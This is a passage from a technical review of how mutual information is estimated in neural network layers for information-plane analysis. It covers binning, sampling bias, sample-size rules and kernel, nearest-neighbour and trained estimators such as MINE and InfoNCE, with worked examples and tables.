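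They also measured the tanh network with bins equally spaced in wX, the value that enters tanh, instead of in the activation that leaves it. On the activation scale, these bins are narrow near −1 and 1 and wide in the middle, so they still separate activations where tanh is flat. With these bins, compression disappeared from most layers. Neither spacing is more correct, since the network itself doesn't use bins.

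The dispute became heated while the paper by Saxe and colleagues was under review. According to Lorenzen and colleagues, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied in the public review forum with a ReLU network that did show both phases, and wrote that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Later experiments did not settle the dispute. Of the 21 studies Lorenzen and colleagues list, six observed compression, six did not and nine had mixed results.

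### Fixed and adaptive ranges

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, objected to the critics' use of a single binning range for all of training, because it makes each measurement depend on activations from other layers and epochs. In their ReLU networks, the largest activation varied by up to a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. If one layer's activations eventually reach 100, then 100 equal bins starting at zero are each 1 unit wide. If another layer's activations all stay below 1, they all fall in the first bin, so the layer's measured entropy is zero even if it produces different activations for every input.

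To fix this, they set new bin edges for every layer at every epoch, so that each bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. The bins are therefore narrow where activations are dense and wide where they are sparse. Repeated values, such as the zeros of ReLU, count only once when the edges are set. As in the original procedure, they computed the entropy of the whole layer's symbol.

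Chelombiev and colleagues used the 2017 task and a similar small network, again with 50 random initialisations. In one ReLU network, two hidden layers compressed when measured with adaptive bins, whereas bins over a fixed range had underestimated the compression. With other initialisations, some networks only fitted, some barely changed, and some compressed first and fitted afterwards, the reverse of the 2017 order. Averaged over all 50, these changes mostly cancelled out, and the ReLU networks showed no distinct phases. The tanh networks still compressed most strongly. Three smooth relatives of ReLU (ELU, Swish and a centred version of softplus) also compressed on average, although none of them flattens out at both ends.

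These results weaken the claim that compression requires a saturating activation function, but they don't show that the two-phase picture holds in general. The variation among the ReLU networks is especially hard to reconcile with a general rule, because only the random initialisation differed. The networks were tiny, and Chelombiev and colleagues say that their way of computing information was "not rigorously derived".

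Equal-count bins also have the side effect of removing the activations' overall scale from the measurement. In the one-neuron model, four such bins give a tanh neuron exactly 2 bits at every weight, as long as the computer can distinguish the activations. For a ReLU neuron, the lowest bin holds the zeros and another eighth of the inputs, and the other three bins hold an eighth each, which gives 1.55 bits at every weight. In a layer with several neurons, the measured entropy still depends on how the neurons vary together, how their ranges compare, and how often exact values recur. But if training draws the activations of a class into a tight cluster, equal-count bins divide that cluster finely, so the measured entropy may hardly fall.

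A simpler adaptive scheme gives each neuron bins of equal width but resizes them to fit the neuron's current range. *A Geometric Perspective on Information Plane Analysis* (Basirat, Geiger and Roth, 2021) compared this scheme with fixed bins on the same ReLU networks. The fixed bins were 0.5 wide, and the adaptive ones were a tenth of the neuron's range at each epoch. The networks classified handwritten digits and contained a layer of only two neurons, so that a scatter plot could show every activation in that layer.

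With a penalty on large weights, the region occupied by this layer's activations shrank from about 47 by 69 units to about 7 by 7. The number of fixed bins it covered fell from roughly 13,000 to about 200, and the measured I(X;T̂) fell too. The adaptive grid had about 100 cells throughout and mainly showed an increase in label information. Without the penalty, the region grew from about 45 by 36 units to 88 by 116, and the fixed bins showed expansion in two of three runs. Both kinds of network ended with almost the same accuracy, 96.6% and 96.4%.

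Basirat and colleagues conclude that fixed bins measure the spread of activations on an absolute scale, while adaptive bins measure it relative to the layer's current range. Rescaling one layer's weights and compensating in the next layer, so that the output stays the same, therefore changes the fixed-bin estimate but not the adaptive one. An analyst checking whether weights have grown might prefer fixed bins, but adaptive bins remove an obvious source of spurious differences between layers or networks.

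Chelombiev and colleagues also found that penalizing large weights made their ReLU networks compress strongly on average. Their bins adjust to each layer's activations, so shrinking all of a layer's activations uniformly cannot explain this result. The penalty must have changed the arrangement of the activations, for example by making some neurons more alike.

### The number of bins

The analyst must choose the number of bins as well as their range. Goldfeld and colleagues measured the 2017 network with bins of several widths. As the bins became narrower, the curves for I(X;T̂) flattened and approached 8.3 nats, the entropy of the 4,096 inputs. Narrower bins normally improve an approximation, and here they brought the estimate closer to the true value. That value is constant, so the more accurate curves no longer showed the changes during training that the plots were meant to reveal.

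Lorenzen and colleagues tested 30, 100 and 256 bins on tanh and ReLU networks, averaging 50 runs each. For tanh, 30 bins reproduced the 2017 result, with two phases visible in each layer. More bins raised both coordinates, and the phases remained visible in the layers that could still be told apart on the plot. For ReLU, 100 bins reproduced the result of Saxe and colleagues, with no compression. Extra bins raised the ReLU values less, probably because ReLU itself discards information when it replaces negative numbers with zero.

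They also measured their networks with rounded activations, which need no separate binning. With 256 levels, these networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. The tanh version compressed in its output layer and last hidden layer, while the information in earlier layers barely changed. The ReLU version compressed only in its output layer. These results partly support both sides. Compression in a tanh network can be real and not merely a product of bins added afterwards, but it reached fewer layers than the 2017 plots suggested, and the tanh and ReLU networks still differed.

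With only 16 levels, more of the tanh network's layers separated on the plane, and the plots resembled the original ones. These networks were also less accurate, and Lorenzen and colleagues infer that coarse binning discards distinctions that a network needs. The inference is indirect, because these networks were trained with activations rounded to 16 levels, while binning sorts activations into 30 bins after they have been computed. It still gives a reason to distrust coarse bins, even when they produce the most interesting plots.

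### Violations of the data processing inequality

In the sweep by Lorenzen and colleagues, the estimates for ReLU with 30 bins were more obviously wrong. The estimated label information rose again at some point in the network, which the data processing inequality rules out for the true values.

A network with two equally likely inputs, one for each label, is enough to show how this happens. Suppose that a tanh neuron gives 0.1 for the first input and 0.2 for the second. With four equal bins between −1 and 1, both activations fall in the third bin, and both coordinates of the information plane are zero. The next layer has one neuron, which computes

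t₂ = tanh(10(t₁ − 0.15))

The second layer's activations are −0.46 and 0.46, which fall in different bins, so both coordinates rise to 1 bit. The layer enlarged a difference that was present in the first layer but too small to put the activations there in different bins, so it created no information.

Binning breaks the theorem's assumption in the same way as noise assumed for the analysis. The second layer receives the exact activation T₁ and not the bin number T̂₁, so the actual chain is

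X → T₁ → T₂ → T̂₂

For this chain, the inequality guarantees only that I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T̂₂). I(X;T₁) is the true information in the first layer, which is infinite for continuous inputs and usually log N for a finite dataset, so the guarantee barely restricts the plotted values. The chain does not determine which of I(X;T̂₁) and I(X;T̂₂) is larger.

Violations of the data processing inequality are most likely when the bins treat neighbouring layers unequally. If one range covers the whole network, a layer with small activations loses more information when binned than a later layer with large ones. Layers of different widths cause a similar problem, as in the network Geiger reviewed, where a layer of two neurons is followed by one of twelve. Adaptive bins reduce the mismatch in scale, but each layer still receives unbinned values from the one before, so the inequality can still fail. It does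 hold in networks that pass their rounded activations forward and in networks with internal noise.

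## Checking that there are enough samples

Binning or rounding activations gives a layer a finite number of states, k, but the analyst still has to estimate how often each one occurs. The plug-in estimate of entropy treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. It works well with many samples per state. With few, the estimate is too low, and with very few, it depends almost entirely on the sample size.

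### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose someone tosses it twice and estimates the entropy from the observed frequencies of heads and tails. The two tosses match half the time, which gives frequencies of 1 and 0 and an estimate of 0 bits. Otherwise the estimate is 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore 0.5 bits, even though the observed frequency of heads is correct on average. The estimate is too low because chance makes the observed frequencies more uneven than the true ones, and uneven frequencies have lower entropy.

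To find the size of the error, Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, splits it into two parts. If p is the true distribution over states and p̂ the observed one, then

Ĥ − H = Σ (p(t) − p̂(t)) log p(t) − D(p̂‖p)

The sum averages zero, because observed frequencies are correct on average. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p̂(t) log(p̂(t)/p(t)), a measure of the mismatch between the two distributions that is never negative. The estimate is therefore too low on average unless only one state is possible. When every state has many samples, D is close to half of Σ (p̂(t) − p(t))²/p(t), and the average of that sum is exactly (k − 1)/N. This gives the first-order bias:

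average Ĥ ≈ H − (k − 1)/(2N) nats

Here k counts only states with non-zero probability.

The approximation fails when k is close to N or larger, but two limits always hold. Paninski proves that the average shortfall is at most log(1 + (k − 1)/N). Since N samples can contain at most N different states, the estimate also cannot exceed log N.

A layer of 20 independent binary neurons, each equally likely to output 0 or 1, has 2²⁰ states (about a million) and an entropy of 20 bits. With 1,000 samples, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. Nearly every sample is in a different state, so the estimate almost reaches that limit. The table gives the average estimate from 1,000 samples, calculated from the binomial distribution, for layers of several widths.

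| Fair binary neurons | True entropy, bits | Average estimate, bits | Shortfall, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.99 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 7 | 6.91 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 8 | 7.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.16 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 12 | 9.73 | 2.27 |
| 20 | 20 | 9.96 | 10.04 |

This bias depends on how many states the layer uses, so it can change during training and distort a plot of changes in entropy. With too few samples, the estimate can miss almost all of a real compression. For example, if training reduced the layer's entropy from 20 bits to 12 by confining it to 4,096 equally likely states, the estimate would fall by only 0.23 bits.

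Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the bias. For the 20-neuron layer, estimates from fresh sets of 1,000 samples would differ from each other by only a few thousandths of a bit. Paninski warns that standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error in such cases, because they reflect only the small random scatter, not the large bias.

Bias corrections help only when the shortage of samples is mild. The Miller–Madow correction adds back the first-order bias, usually with the number of observed states in place of k. Since that number cannot exceed N, the correction adds less than half a nat (0.72 bits). The jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each sample left out in turn, adds about one nat (1.44 bits) when samples are very scarce. Neither correction would raise the 20-neuron estimate above 11.5 bits.

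### Seven neurons or ten

Nothnagel and Geiger simulated this problem before measuring their binary networks. They drew 1,000 samples from layers of 1 to 20 independent binary neurons, with the probability of a 1 set to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and averaged 20 runs. The estimates began to fall below the true entropy at about seven or eight neurons, then levelled off towards log₂ 1,000 (about 10 bits), the highest estimate possible from 1,000 samples. At a probability of 0.9, the true entropy of 20 neurons is only 9.4 bits. An estimate can therefore be too low even when the true entropy is below that maximum.

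Their rule of thumb is that 800 samples are enough for about seven binary neurons and 10,000 samples for about ten. They kept to layers of roughly this size when they compared 375 trained networks. The rule comes from a theorem that Wu and Yang (2014) proved in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*. They studied the worst-case mean squared error, which is the average squared error for whichever distribution over k states is hardest to estimate. Up to constant factors, it is

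plug-in: (k/N)² + (log k)²/N

best possible estimator: (k/(N log k))² + (log k)²/N

In each line, the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The variance terms are the same, so once the plug-in estimate's variance exceeds its squared bias, it is as good as any other estimate to within a constant factor. This happens when N is at least of order k²/(log k)², and statisticians then call the estimate rate-optimal.

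Rate-optimality compares the plug-in estimate with other estimators, so an estimate can fail this test and still be accurate enough for the analyst's purpose. For the plug-in estimate's worst-case error to be small, N only has to be much larger than k. Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014) also derived this condition in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*. The best estimators need only N of order k/log k. With fewer samples, no estimator is reliable for every distribution.

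The next table compares these conditions for fully used binary layers. The middle column of sample sizes comes from the first-order bias. The other two columns set the unknown constants to 1, so they show how the requirements grow, not exact thresholds.

| Binary neurons | k/ln k (best estimators) | N for a plug-in bias of 0.1 bits | k²/(ln k)² (plug-in rate-optimal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26 | 920 | 700 |
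| 10 | 150 | 7,400 | 22,000 |
| 13 | 910 | 59,000 | 830,000 |
| 20 | 76,000 | 7.6 million | 5.7 billion |

For wide layers, rate-optimality requires far more samples than keeping the bias small, but for seven neurons it requires slightly fewer than limiting the bias to 0.1 bits. The number of samples required also depends on the base of the logarithm. Nothnagel and Geiger's figures fit k²/(log k)² with base-2 logarithms, which gives 1,024 samples for eight neurons and about 10,500 for ten. With natural logarithms, which Wu and Yang use, ten neurons would need about 22,000. The theorem does not specify the constant, so it cannot show whether 10,000 samples are enough for nine or ten neurons.

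The rule is still sensible for the entropy of a layer, because it keeps the bias near 0.1 bits in both its cases. But it isn't a strict limit. With 10,000 samples, a layer of 12 fair binary neurons would have a bias of about 0.3 bits, which might be acceptable to someone studying a fall of 5 bits.

All these conditions also assume the worst case. A layer that has collapsed to ten patterns, one per class, needs far fewer samples than its width suggests. But as Nothnagel and Geiger point out, the analyst doesn't know the true entropy in advance.

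### Label information usually comes out too high

In a deterministic network I(X;T) equals H(T), so its estimate is too low. The estimate of I(T;Y) usually errs in the opposite direction. It is the difference H(T) − H(T|Y), and the analyst has to estimate H(T|Y) separately within each class, from fewer samples. The entropy being subtracted is therefore further below its true value than the entropy it is subtracted from. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, give the first-order result:

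bias of I(T;Y) ≈ (Σ (k_y − 1) − (k − 1))/(2N) nats

where k_y is the number of states possible within class y. Paninski notes that the bias can be negative when few combinations of state and label occur, so the upward direction is typical but not guaranteed.

Suppose ten fair binary neurons are independent of the label, and we have 10,000 samples in ten classes of 1,000. The estimate of H(T) is less than 0.1 bits too low, but the estimate within each class is 0.84 bits too low. The layer therefore seems to carry about 0.77 bits of information about the label when it carries none. This case satisfies the rule of ten neurons for 10,000 samples, so the rule is too lenient for the vertical axis of the information plane. In simulated recordings of brain cells with 256 possible responses, Ince and colleagues found the bias negligible only with at least 32 samples per response for each stimulus.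 By that standard, 1,000 samples per class are enough for about 31 states, or five binary neurons.

When every sample has its own state, each state occurs with only one label, so the estimated I(T;Y) equals the full entropy of the labels even if the activations are random. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports that standard corrections did not fix the estimates in this case. Miller–Madow overcorrected by several bits, producing negative values. Three other corrections left the estimate within 0.069 bits of the label entropy, so a small correction does not show that the bias is small.

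The same error has inflated published results in linguistics. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, repeated a study of the link between the grammatical gender of inanimate nouns and the adjectives that modify them. For Spanish, the plug-in estimate of mutual information was 20.5% of the maximum, while a Bayesian estimator that had done better in their tests gave 10.5%. The link was still statistically significant in five of the seven languages, so the bias had exaggerated a real effect.

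With too few samples, a layer usually appears too far left and too high on the information plane, which is also where an efficient representation would lie.

### In what sense the analysis of quantised networks is exact

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided sampling error in their networks with 256 activation levels by treating the dataset as the whole population. They counted states over all the training and test data, so the frequencies are the true probabilities by definition, and the plug-in formula gives the exact mutual information for that population.

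This definition is correct for the 2017 task because Lorenzen and colleagues used all 4,096 possible inputs. The contrast they found between tanh and ReLU networks therefore has no sampling error. Nothnagel and Geiger needed a limit of seven neurons for the same task because they used only the roughly 800 patterns held out from training. They would not have needed the limit if they had used all 4,096.

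Handwritten digits are different, because the images in MNIST are only a sample of the digits people might write. Lorenzen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for the uncertainty this causes. They trained a network with hidden ReLU layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons. Its later layers showed a clear fitting phase, with small compression phases at around epoch 1,500. Even the layer of two neurons had 65,536 possible states, nearly as many as the 70,000 images. The narrow layers also limited accuracy to about 90%. Networks without this bottleneck exceeded 95%, but the measured information in almost all their layers stayed at its maximum throughout training.

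Nothnagel and Geiger object that values like these are weak evidence about the underlying distribution. Eight neurons with 256 levels each have 2⁶⁴ states, about 10¹⁹, and by their rule a reliable estimate would need about 10³⁵ samples. They add that the values were close to log N in early layers and epochs, a sign that the estimates had saturated. Their threshold is strict, but keeping the worst-case bias small would still require far more than 10¹⁹ samples. The objection applies to MNIST if the aim is to describe digits in general, but not to the 2017 task.

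An exact value can still be uninformative. In one experiment, Lorenzen and colleagues first trained their networks on shuffled labels for the 2017 task. I(X;T) rose in every layer distinguishable on the plot, and I(T;Y), measured against the true labels, rose with it in the hidden layers, even though the networks had learned nothing about the true rule. The layers had come to distinguish more of the 4,096 inputs, and a layer that does so tends to have more information about the labels.

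Coarser rounding doesn't necessarily help in a wide layer. Goldfeld and colleagues measured a convolutional network, a standard design for images, on 10,000 MNIST digits with only two bins per neuron, one for activations up to zero and one for those above. At every epoch, the measured entropy of its hidden layers was about 9.21 nats, or ln 10,000, which is the maximum for 10,000 images. One of those layers has 128 neurons, which allow 2¹²⁸ patterns, so almost every image had its own. When they measured that layer's neurons one at a time, the entropy of most of them fell gradually during training. Single neurons have far fewer states, so their entropies are easier to estimate, but they don't add up to the entropy of the layer.

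### Tests to run

The quickest check is to compare each estimate of I(X;T) with log N. A value close to log N means that nearly every sample has its own state. The analyst can also count the states that occur only once, f₁, and use 1 − f₁/N to estimate the probability that a new sample would fall in a state already seen. For 20 fair binary neurons and 1,000 samples, this estimate is close to zero.

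An estimate below the ceiling may still be biased, so the next test is to vary N. If the estimate has saturated, halving the sample lowers it by a full bit. If samples are plentiful, it hardly moves. Between these extremes, Ince and colleagues describe a correction that averages the estimates from two halves and four quarters of the data and fits the results to

estimate(N) = true value + a/N + b/N²

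This curve is valid only when every state has many samples. In the 20-neuron example, estimates of roughly 10, 9 and 8 bits would extrapolate to about 11.3 bits, which is plausible but almost 9 bits too low. Shuffling the labels and repeating the calculation is a further check for label information, because any information that remains on average is bias.

A second estimator is also useful. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses both a bias-corrected plug-in estimate and an estimator that Paninski designed to limit the worst-case error. It reports very small sampling errors for both, because there were far more samples than states.

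The most direct test is to run the estimator on artificial data of known entropy, with the same N, number of neurons and number of levels as the real measurement. For independent binary neurons that output 1 with probabilities p₁ to p_d, the true entropy is the sum of the individual neurons' entropies, so the error is easy to calculate. The analyst can copy these probabilities from the trained network. Because a plot of training is used to look for changes in entropy, the artificial data should also include a fall about as large as the one the analyst hopes to detect. If the estimator misses that fall, a flat curve from the real network is not evidence that compression is absent.

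## Estimating without bins: kernels, nearest neighbours and trained estimators

In a wide layer, almost every sample has its own combination of bins, so counting the combinations measures little more than the sample size. Other estimators use the distances between activation vectors or train a second neural network to estimate the information. They often work better with small samples, but each depends on an assumption or a setting that the analyst chooses. In a deterministic network, their estimates of I(X;T) still depend on some loss of precision, as binned estimates do.

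### Kernel density estimates

A kernel density estimate places a small Gaussian bump, the kernel, on each activation vector and treats the average of the N bumps as the distribution of T. This is equivalent to assuming Gaussian noise Z for the analysis, and the width s of the kernel is the standard deviation of that noise. No simple formula gives the entropy of such a mixture, but Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, proved that the distances between the bumps are enough to bound it. If rᵢⱼ is the distance between the activation vectors of samples i and j, the bounds in nats are

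lower: −(1/N) Σᵢ ln[(1/N) Σⱼ exp(−rᵢⱼ²/8s²)]

upper: −(1/N) Σᵢ ln[(1/N) Σⱼ exp(−rᵢⱼ²/2s²)]

and I(X;T+Z) lies between them. The inner sum is a soft count of the samples close to sample i. If n samples coincide and all the others are far away, the term for each of them is ln(N/n), exactly as in the plug-in formula. Both bounds therefore lie between 0 and ln N. They agree when the activations form tight, well-separated clusters, because every pair then counts as either identical or fully distinct. The calculation needs one distance for each pair of samples, about 50 million for 10,000 samples, which is little work for a computer. Matrix-based entropy also starts from pairwise similarities but computes a different quantity from them.

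Suppose a neuron gives four inputs the activations 0, 1, 100 and 101. The measured information depends on the kernel width:

| Kernel width s | Lower bound, bits | Upper bound, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The narrowest kernel keeps all four inputs apart, a width of 10 merges each close pair, and the widest merges everything. The kernel width therefore acts like a bin size. Unlike bins, kernels have no edges, so two nearly equal activations never count as fully different.

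The choice of width also affects conclusions about real networks. Saxe and colleagues used a fixed width and found no compression in a small ReLU network. Geiger reports that Chelombiev and colleagues found compression late in training in a network of the same design when they adapted the width to each layer's largest activation at each epoch. Geiger also notes that Saxe and colleagues' kernel upper bound often fell below their binned estimate. Both numbers can be right because kernels and bins discard different details, but they shouldn't be plotted together.

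### Nearest neighbours

Samples tend to be closer to their neighbours where the probability density is higher. The distance from a sample to its q-th nearest neighbour can therefore be used to estimate the density around it, if the density is roughly constant over that distance. Averaging the logarithms of these densities and reversing the sign gives an estimate of differential entropy.

Since I(X;T) = h(X) + h(T) − h(X,T), one could estimate the three entropies separately. But the joint space of X and T has more dimensions, so the q-th neighbour lies much farther away there, and, as *MIC* (2008) explains, the three errors probably do not cancel. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, instead set the distances once, in the joint space. For each sample, they find the q nearest neighbours there, then count how many samples are at least that close in X alone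 (nₓ) and in T alone (nₜ). One of their two formulas is

I(X;T) ≈ ψ(N) + ψ(q) − 1/q − average of [ψ(nₓ) + ψ(nₜ)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Suppose that N = 10,000 and q = 10, and that a sample has 50 neighbours in X and 50 in T. If X and T were unrelated, we would expect 50 × 50/10,000 = 0.25 samples to be close in both. There are 10, which is 40 times as many, so this sample contributes roughly ln 40, or 3.7 nats.

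The method needs no training and has only one setting, q. It resolves finer detail where data are plentiful. In tests by Kraskov and colleagues, the estimate averaged zero for independent variables, whatever their distributions or dimensions. Gao, Oh and Viswanath proved in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016) that the estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows.

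The estimator can converge very slowly in high dimensions, because even the nearest of several thousand samples is far away and the density changes over that distance. Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, tested it on pairs of Gaussian vectors that shared exactly 1 bit of information through a single pair of coordinates. Once the vectors had 13 dimensions, the error was at least 0.1 bits at every sample size they tried, up to 10,000.

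The formula also cannot give an estimate above ψ(N) − ψ(q) − 1/q, because neither nₓ nor nₜ can be smaller than q. For 10,000 samples and q = 1, this limit is 8.8 nats, slightly below ln N. The astronomy paper *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) points out that repeated values cause another problem. The distance between identical samples is zero, which makes an entropy estimate minus infinity and can bias the mutual information estimate. ReLU layers can produce such repeats, since every input that switches off all the neurons gives the same vector of zeros. Adding a little noise removes the repeats, but the analyst then has to choose how much to add.

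### Sampling in noisy networks

Goldfeld and colleagues designed an estimator for their networks with internal Gaussian noise. It estimates h(T) and the average of h(T|X = x) over the inputs, then subtracts that average from h(T).

The last step in each hidden layer adds Gaussian noise of known size, so only the distribution of the vectors before that step is unknown. To estimate h(T), the method runs n inputs through the network, records each vector just before the layer's noise is added, and builds a Gaussian mixture by centring a Gaussian as wide as the noise on each vector. To estimate h(T|X = x), it runs the input x many times and builds a second mixture in the same way, since noise in earlier layers changes the recorded vector on each run. It then estimates the entropy of each mixture by drawing random points from it and averaging −ln of the density at those points.

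The result resembles a kernel density estimate, but the width is the network's own noise level s, so the analyst cannot adjust it after training. The method also has a guarantee. For activations between −1 and 1 and n samples per mixture, the average error is at most

(8cᵈ + d ln(1 + 1/s²))/(4√n)

where c is a constant. The error limit shrinks only with the square root of n, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many samples. It also grows exponentially with the number of neurons, d. A cleverer estimator would not remove this problem, because an earlier theorem shows that every good estimator for this task needs a number of samples exponential in d.

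In one example, Goldfeld and colleagues wanted an error of at most 0.8, a tenth of the plot's vertical range. The theorem required 4 billion samples, more than they could compute. They reduced the number of samples and found that 4 million sufficed, since adding more did not change the estimates. With a thousandth of the samples, the theorem's error bound is about 32 times larger, or roughly 25, which is three times the plot's vertical range. The support for the curves' accuracy is therefore the stability check, not the theorem. The check is reasonable evidence because the theorem's bound covers the worst possible input distribution, but a bias that shrinks very slowly could also pass the check.

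### Trained lower bounds

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell real pairs, an input with its own activations, from shuffled pairs, an input with another input's activations. This is possible if T carries information about X, and the better the classifier can do it, the more information T must carry.

To make this precise, let p(x,t) be the distribution of real pairs and p(x)p(t) that of shuffled pairs. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is the average of ln[p(x,t)/(p(x)p(t))] over real pairs. Now take any function f(x,t) that gives each pair a score, and define

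r(x,t) = p(x)p(t) exp(f(x,t))/A

where A is the average of exp(f) over shuffled pairs, so that r is also a probability distribution. Multiplying and dividing by r inside the logarithm gives

I(X;T) = average over real pairs of ln[r(x,t)/(p(x)p(t))] + D(p‖r)

The divergence D cannot be negative, and the logarithm equals f − ln A. Therefore

I(X;T) ≥ (average of f over real pairs) − ln(average of exp(f) over shuffled pairs)

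This is the Donsker–Varadhan bound. It holds for every bounded f, and it is exact when f is the logarithm of p(x,t)/(p(x)p(t)). Mutual information neural estimation (MINE) trains a neural network as f to make the right-hand side as large as possible. Using MINE for an information plane requires training a separate network for each layer and epoch, which takes much more computation than counting or measuring distances.

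InfoNCE uses a multiple-choice version of the task. Given an input and M activation vectors, of which only one belongs to it, the network scores each candidate:

I(X;T) ≥ ln M + average of ln[exp(f(x,t))/Σⱼ exp(f(x,tⱼ))]

The fraction is the probability assigned to the right candidate. It cannot exceed 1, so the estimate cannot exceed ln M. With 128 candidates, the maximum is 4.85 nats, however much information the layer carries.

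MINE has no such ceiling, but its second term is hard to estimate. Suppose the true information is 20 nats and every real pair has the ideal score of 20. Only about one shuffled pair in 500 million has that score, yet these pairs contribute almost all of the average of exp(f). A sample of 10,000 shuffled pairs would almost certainly contain none of them. The computed average would then be far too small, and the estimate would exceed the true information even though the bound is valid for exact averages.

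### The limit of 2 ln N + 5

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no better design can fully solve this problem. Suppose a method takes N samples and returns a number that, with at least 99% probability, does not exceed the true mutual information, whatever the distribution. Then for N of at least 50, the number it returns is at most

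2 ln N + 5 nats

with at least 96% probability, again for any distribution. For 10,000 samples, the limit is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits. Guaranteeing 100 nats would take around 4 × 10²⁰ samples.

For discrete variables, mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of X, so a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on that entropy. The proof starts with a variable that has an enormous number of rare values and constructs a decoy from it. The decoy keeps the most common values, up to a number proportional to N², and spreads the remaining probability evenly over an equal number of replacements. It has so few values that its entropy is at most 2 ln N plus a constant. But a sample of N draws from either variable is unlikely to contain any of the replaced values or their replacements twice, so the pattern of repeats looks the same. A method that is reliable for the decoy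 must return a small number for it, and will therefore return a small number for the original too.

McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original MINE paper, which claimed that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. The proof misapplied a standard inequality, and the corrected number grows exponentially with the range of the scores.

The theorem still allows accurate estimates that lack a guarantee, and guarantees that rely on assumptions about the distribution, such as a small number of possible values. It matters mainly for the horizontal axis of the information plane, because a layer may carry hundreds of nats of information about an image or a passage of text. It has little effect on the vertical axis, since information about ten classes cannot exceed 2.3 nats.

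McAllester and Stratos propose fitting one probability model to X alone and another to X given Y, then subtracting the second model's average log loss from the first's. Each loss is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, and an analyst can measure it accurately from a modest sample. The difference between the two losses is not a bound on the mutual information, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

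They tested this difference-of-entropies estimator on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors, with 3,000 training steps of 128 samples each. All values are in nats.

| Estimator | True value 4.13 | True value 18.41 | True value 106.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| InfoNCE | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Difference of entropies, Gaussian models | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |
| Difference of entropies, logistic models | 4.13 | 18.42 | 104.16 |

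The new estimator is clearly the most accurate, but the test favoured it because the Gaussian models had the same form as the data and the logistic ones had a similar form. McAllester and Stratos also tuned every method to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the true value, which nobody knows for a real layer. On real English–German sentence pairs, the method gave 54.7 bits. Shuffled pairs, which share no information, gave −2.6 bits. Mutual information cannot be negative, so this result is a useful indication of the size of the error.

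### Compressing the activations first

The activations of a layer with a thousand neurons may vary in only a few independent ways. If so, an analyst can compress them to a few numbers and apply a nearest-neighbour estimator to those. By the data processing inequality, compression cannot add information, but the analyst still needs to estimate how much it loses.

Compression can discard all of the mutual information an estimator is meant to measure. In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) proved that, for any amount of mutual information, there are variables that share that amount but lose all of it under the linear compression with the smallest squared error. For example, if one neuron varies widely at random and another varies slightly but determines the label, compressing the two this way to a single number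 keeps the first and drops the second.

The method did well on artificial images of rectangles and blurred spots with known mutual information. Butakov and colleagues then applied it to a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, with a little multiplicative noise after each layer. They found no clear large-scale compression phase. The measured information rose and fell several times, and the number of phases seemed to vary between layers. They had reduced each image and each set of activations to four numbers, although earlier work put the dimension of these images at about 12 or 13. Some of the rises and falls could therefore reflect changes in what the four numbers captured.

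Gowri and colleagues reduced the risk of dropping the wrong information by training the compression to keep what the two variables share. Their networks are trained to reconstruct each variable from its own compressed version and also from the other's. The team fits the networks on half the samples and applies the Kraskov estimator to the other half, so that overfitting does not create spurious information. In the 1-bit Gaussian test, this method never needed more than 4,000 samples at up to 50 dimensions, whereas MINE failed at 25 dimensions and above, and InfoNCE at 37 and above. The advantage disappeared when every coordinate of one vector was correlated with a coordinate of the other, because eight numbers per variable could no longer hold the shared information.

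They also tested pairs of real 1,024-dimensional vectors from a protein language model, chosen so that each pair shared a known amount of information between 0 and 1 bit. MINE and InfoNCE nearly always returned zero. The Kraskov estimator ranked the datasets well but underestimated the values, by a different amount than in a similar test on images. The compression method stayed close to the true values. That result is encouraging for work on hidden states, but 1 bit about a yes-or-no property is far less than a layer carries about its whole input.

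### Sliced mutual information

Sliced mutual information avoids high dimensions by projecting X and T onto random directions, measuring the mutual information between the two resulting numbers, and averaging over many pairs of directions. It is zero only when X and T are independent, it needs relatively few samples, and researchers have used it to study neural networks. But it is a different quantity from mutual information, and *Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) showed that one can rise while the other falls.

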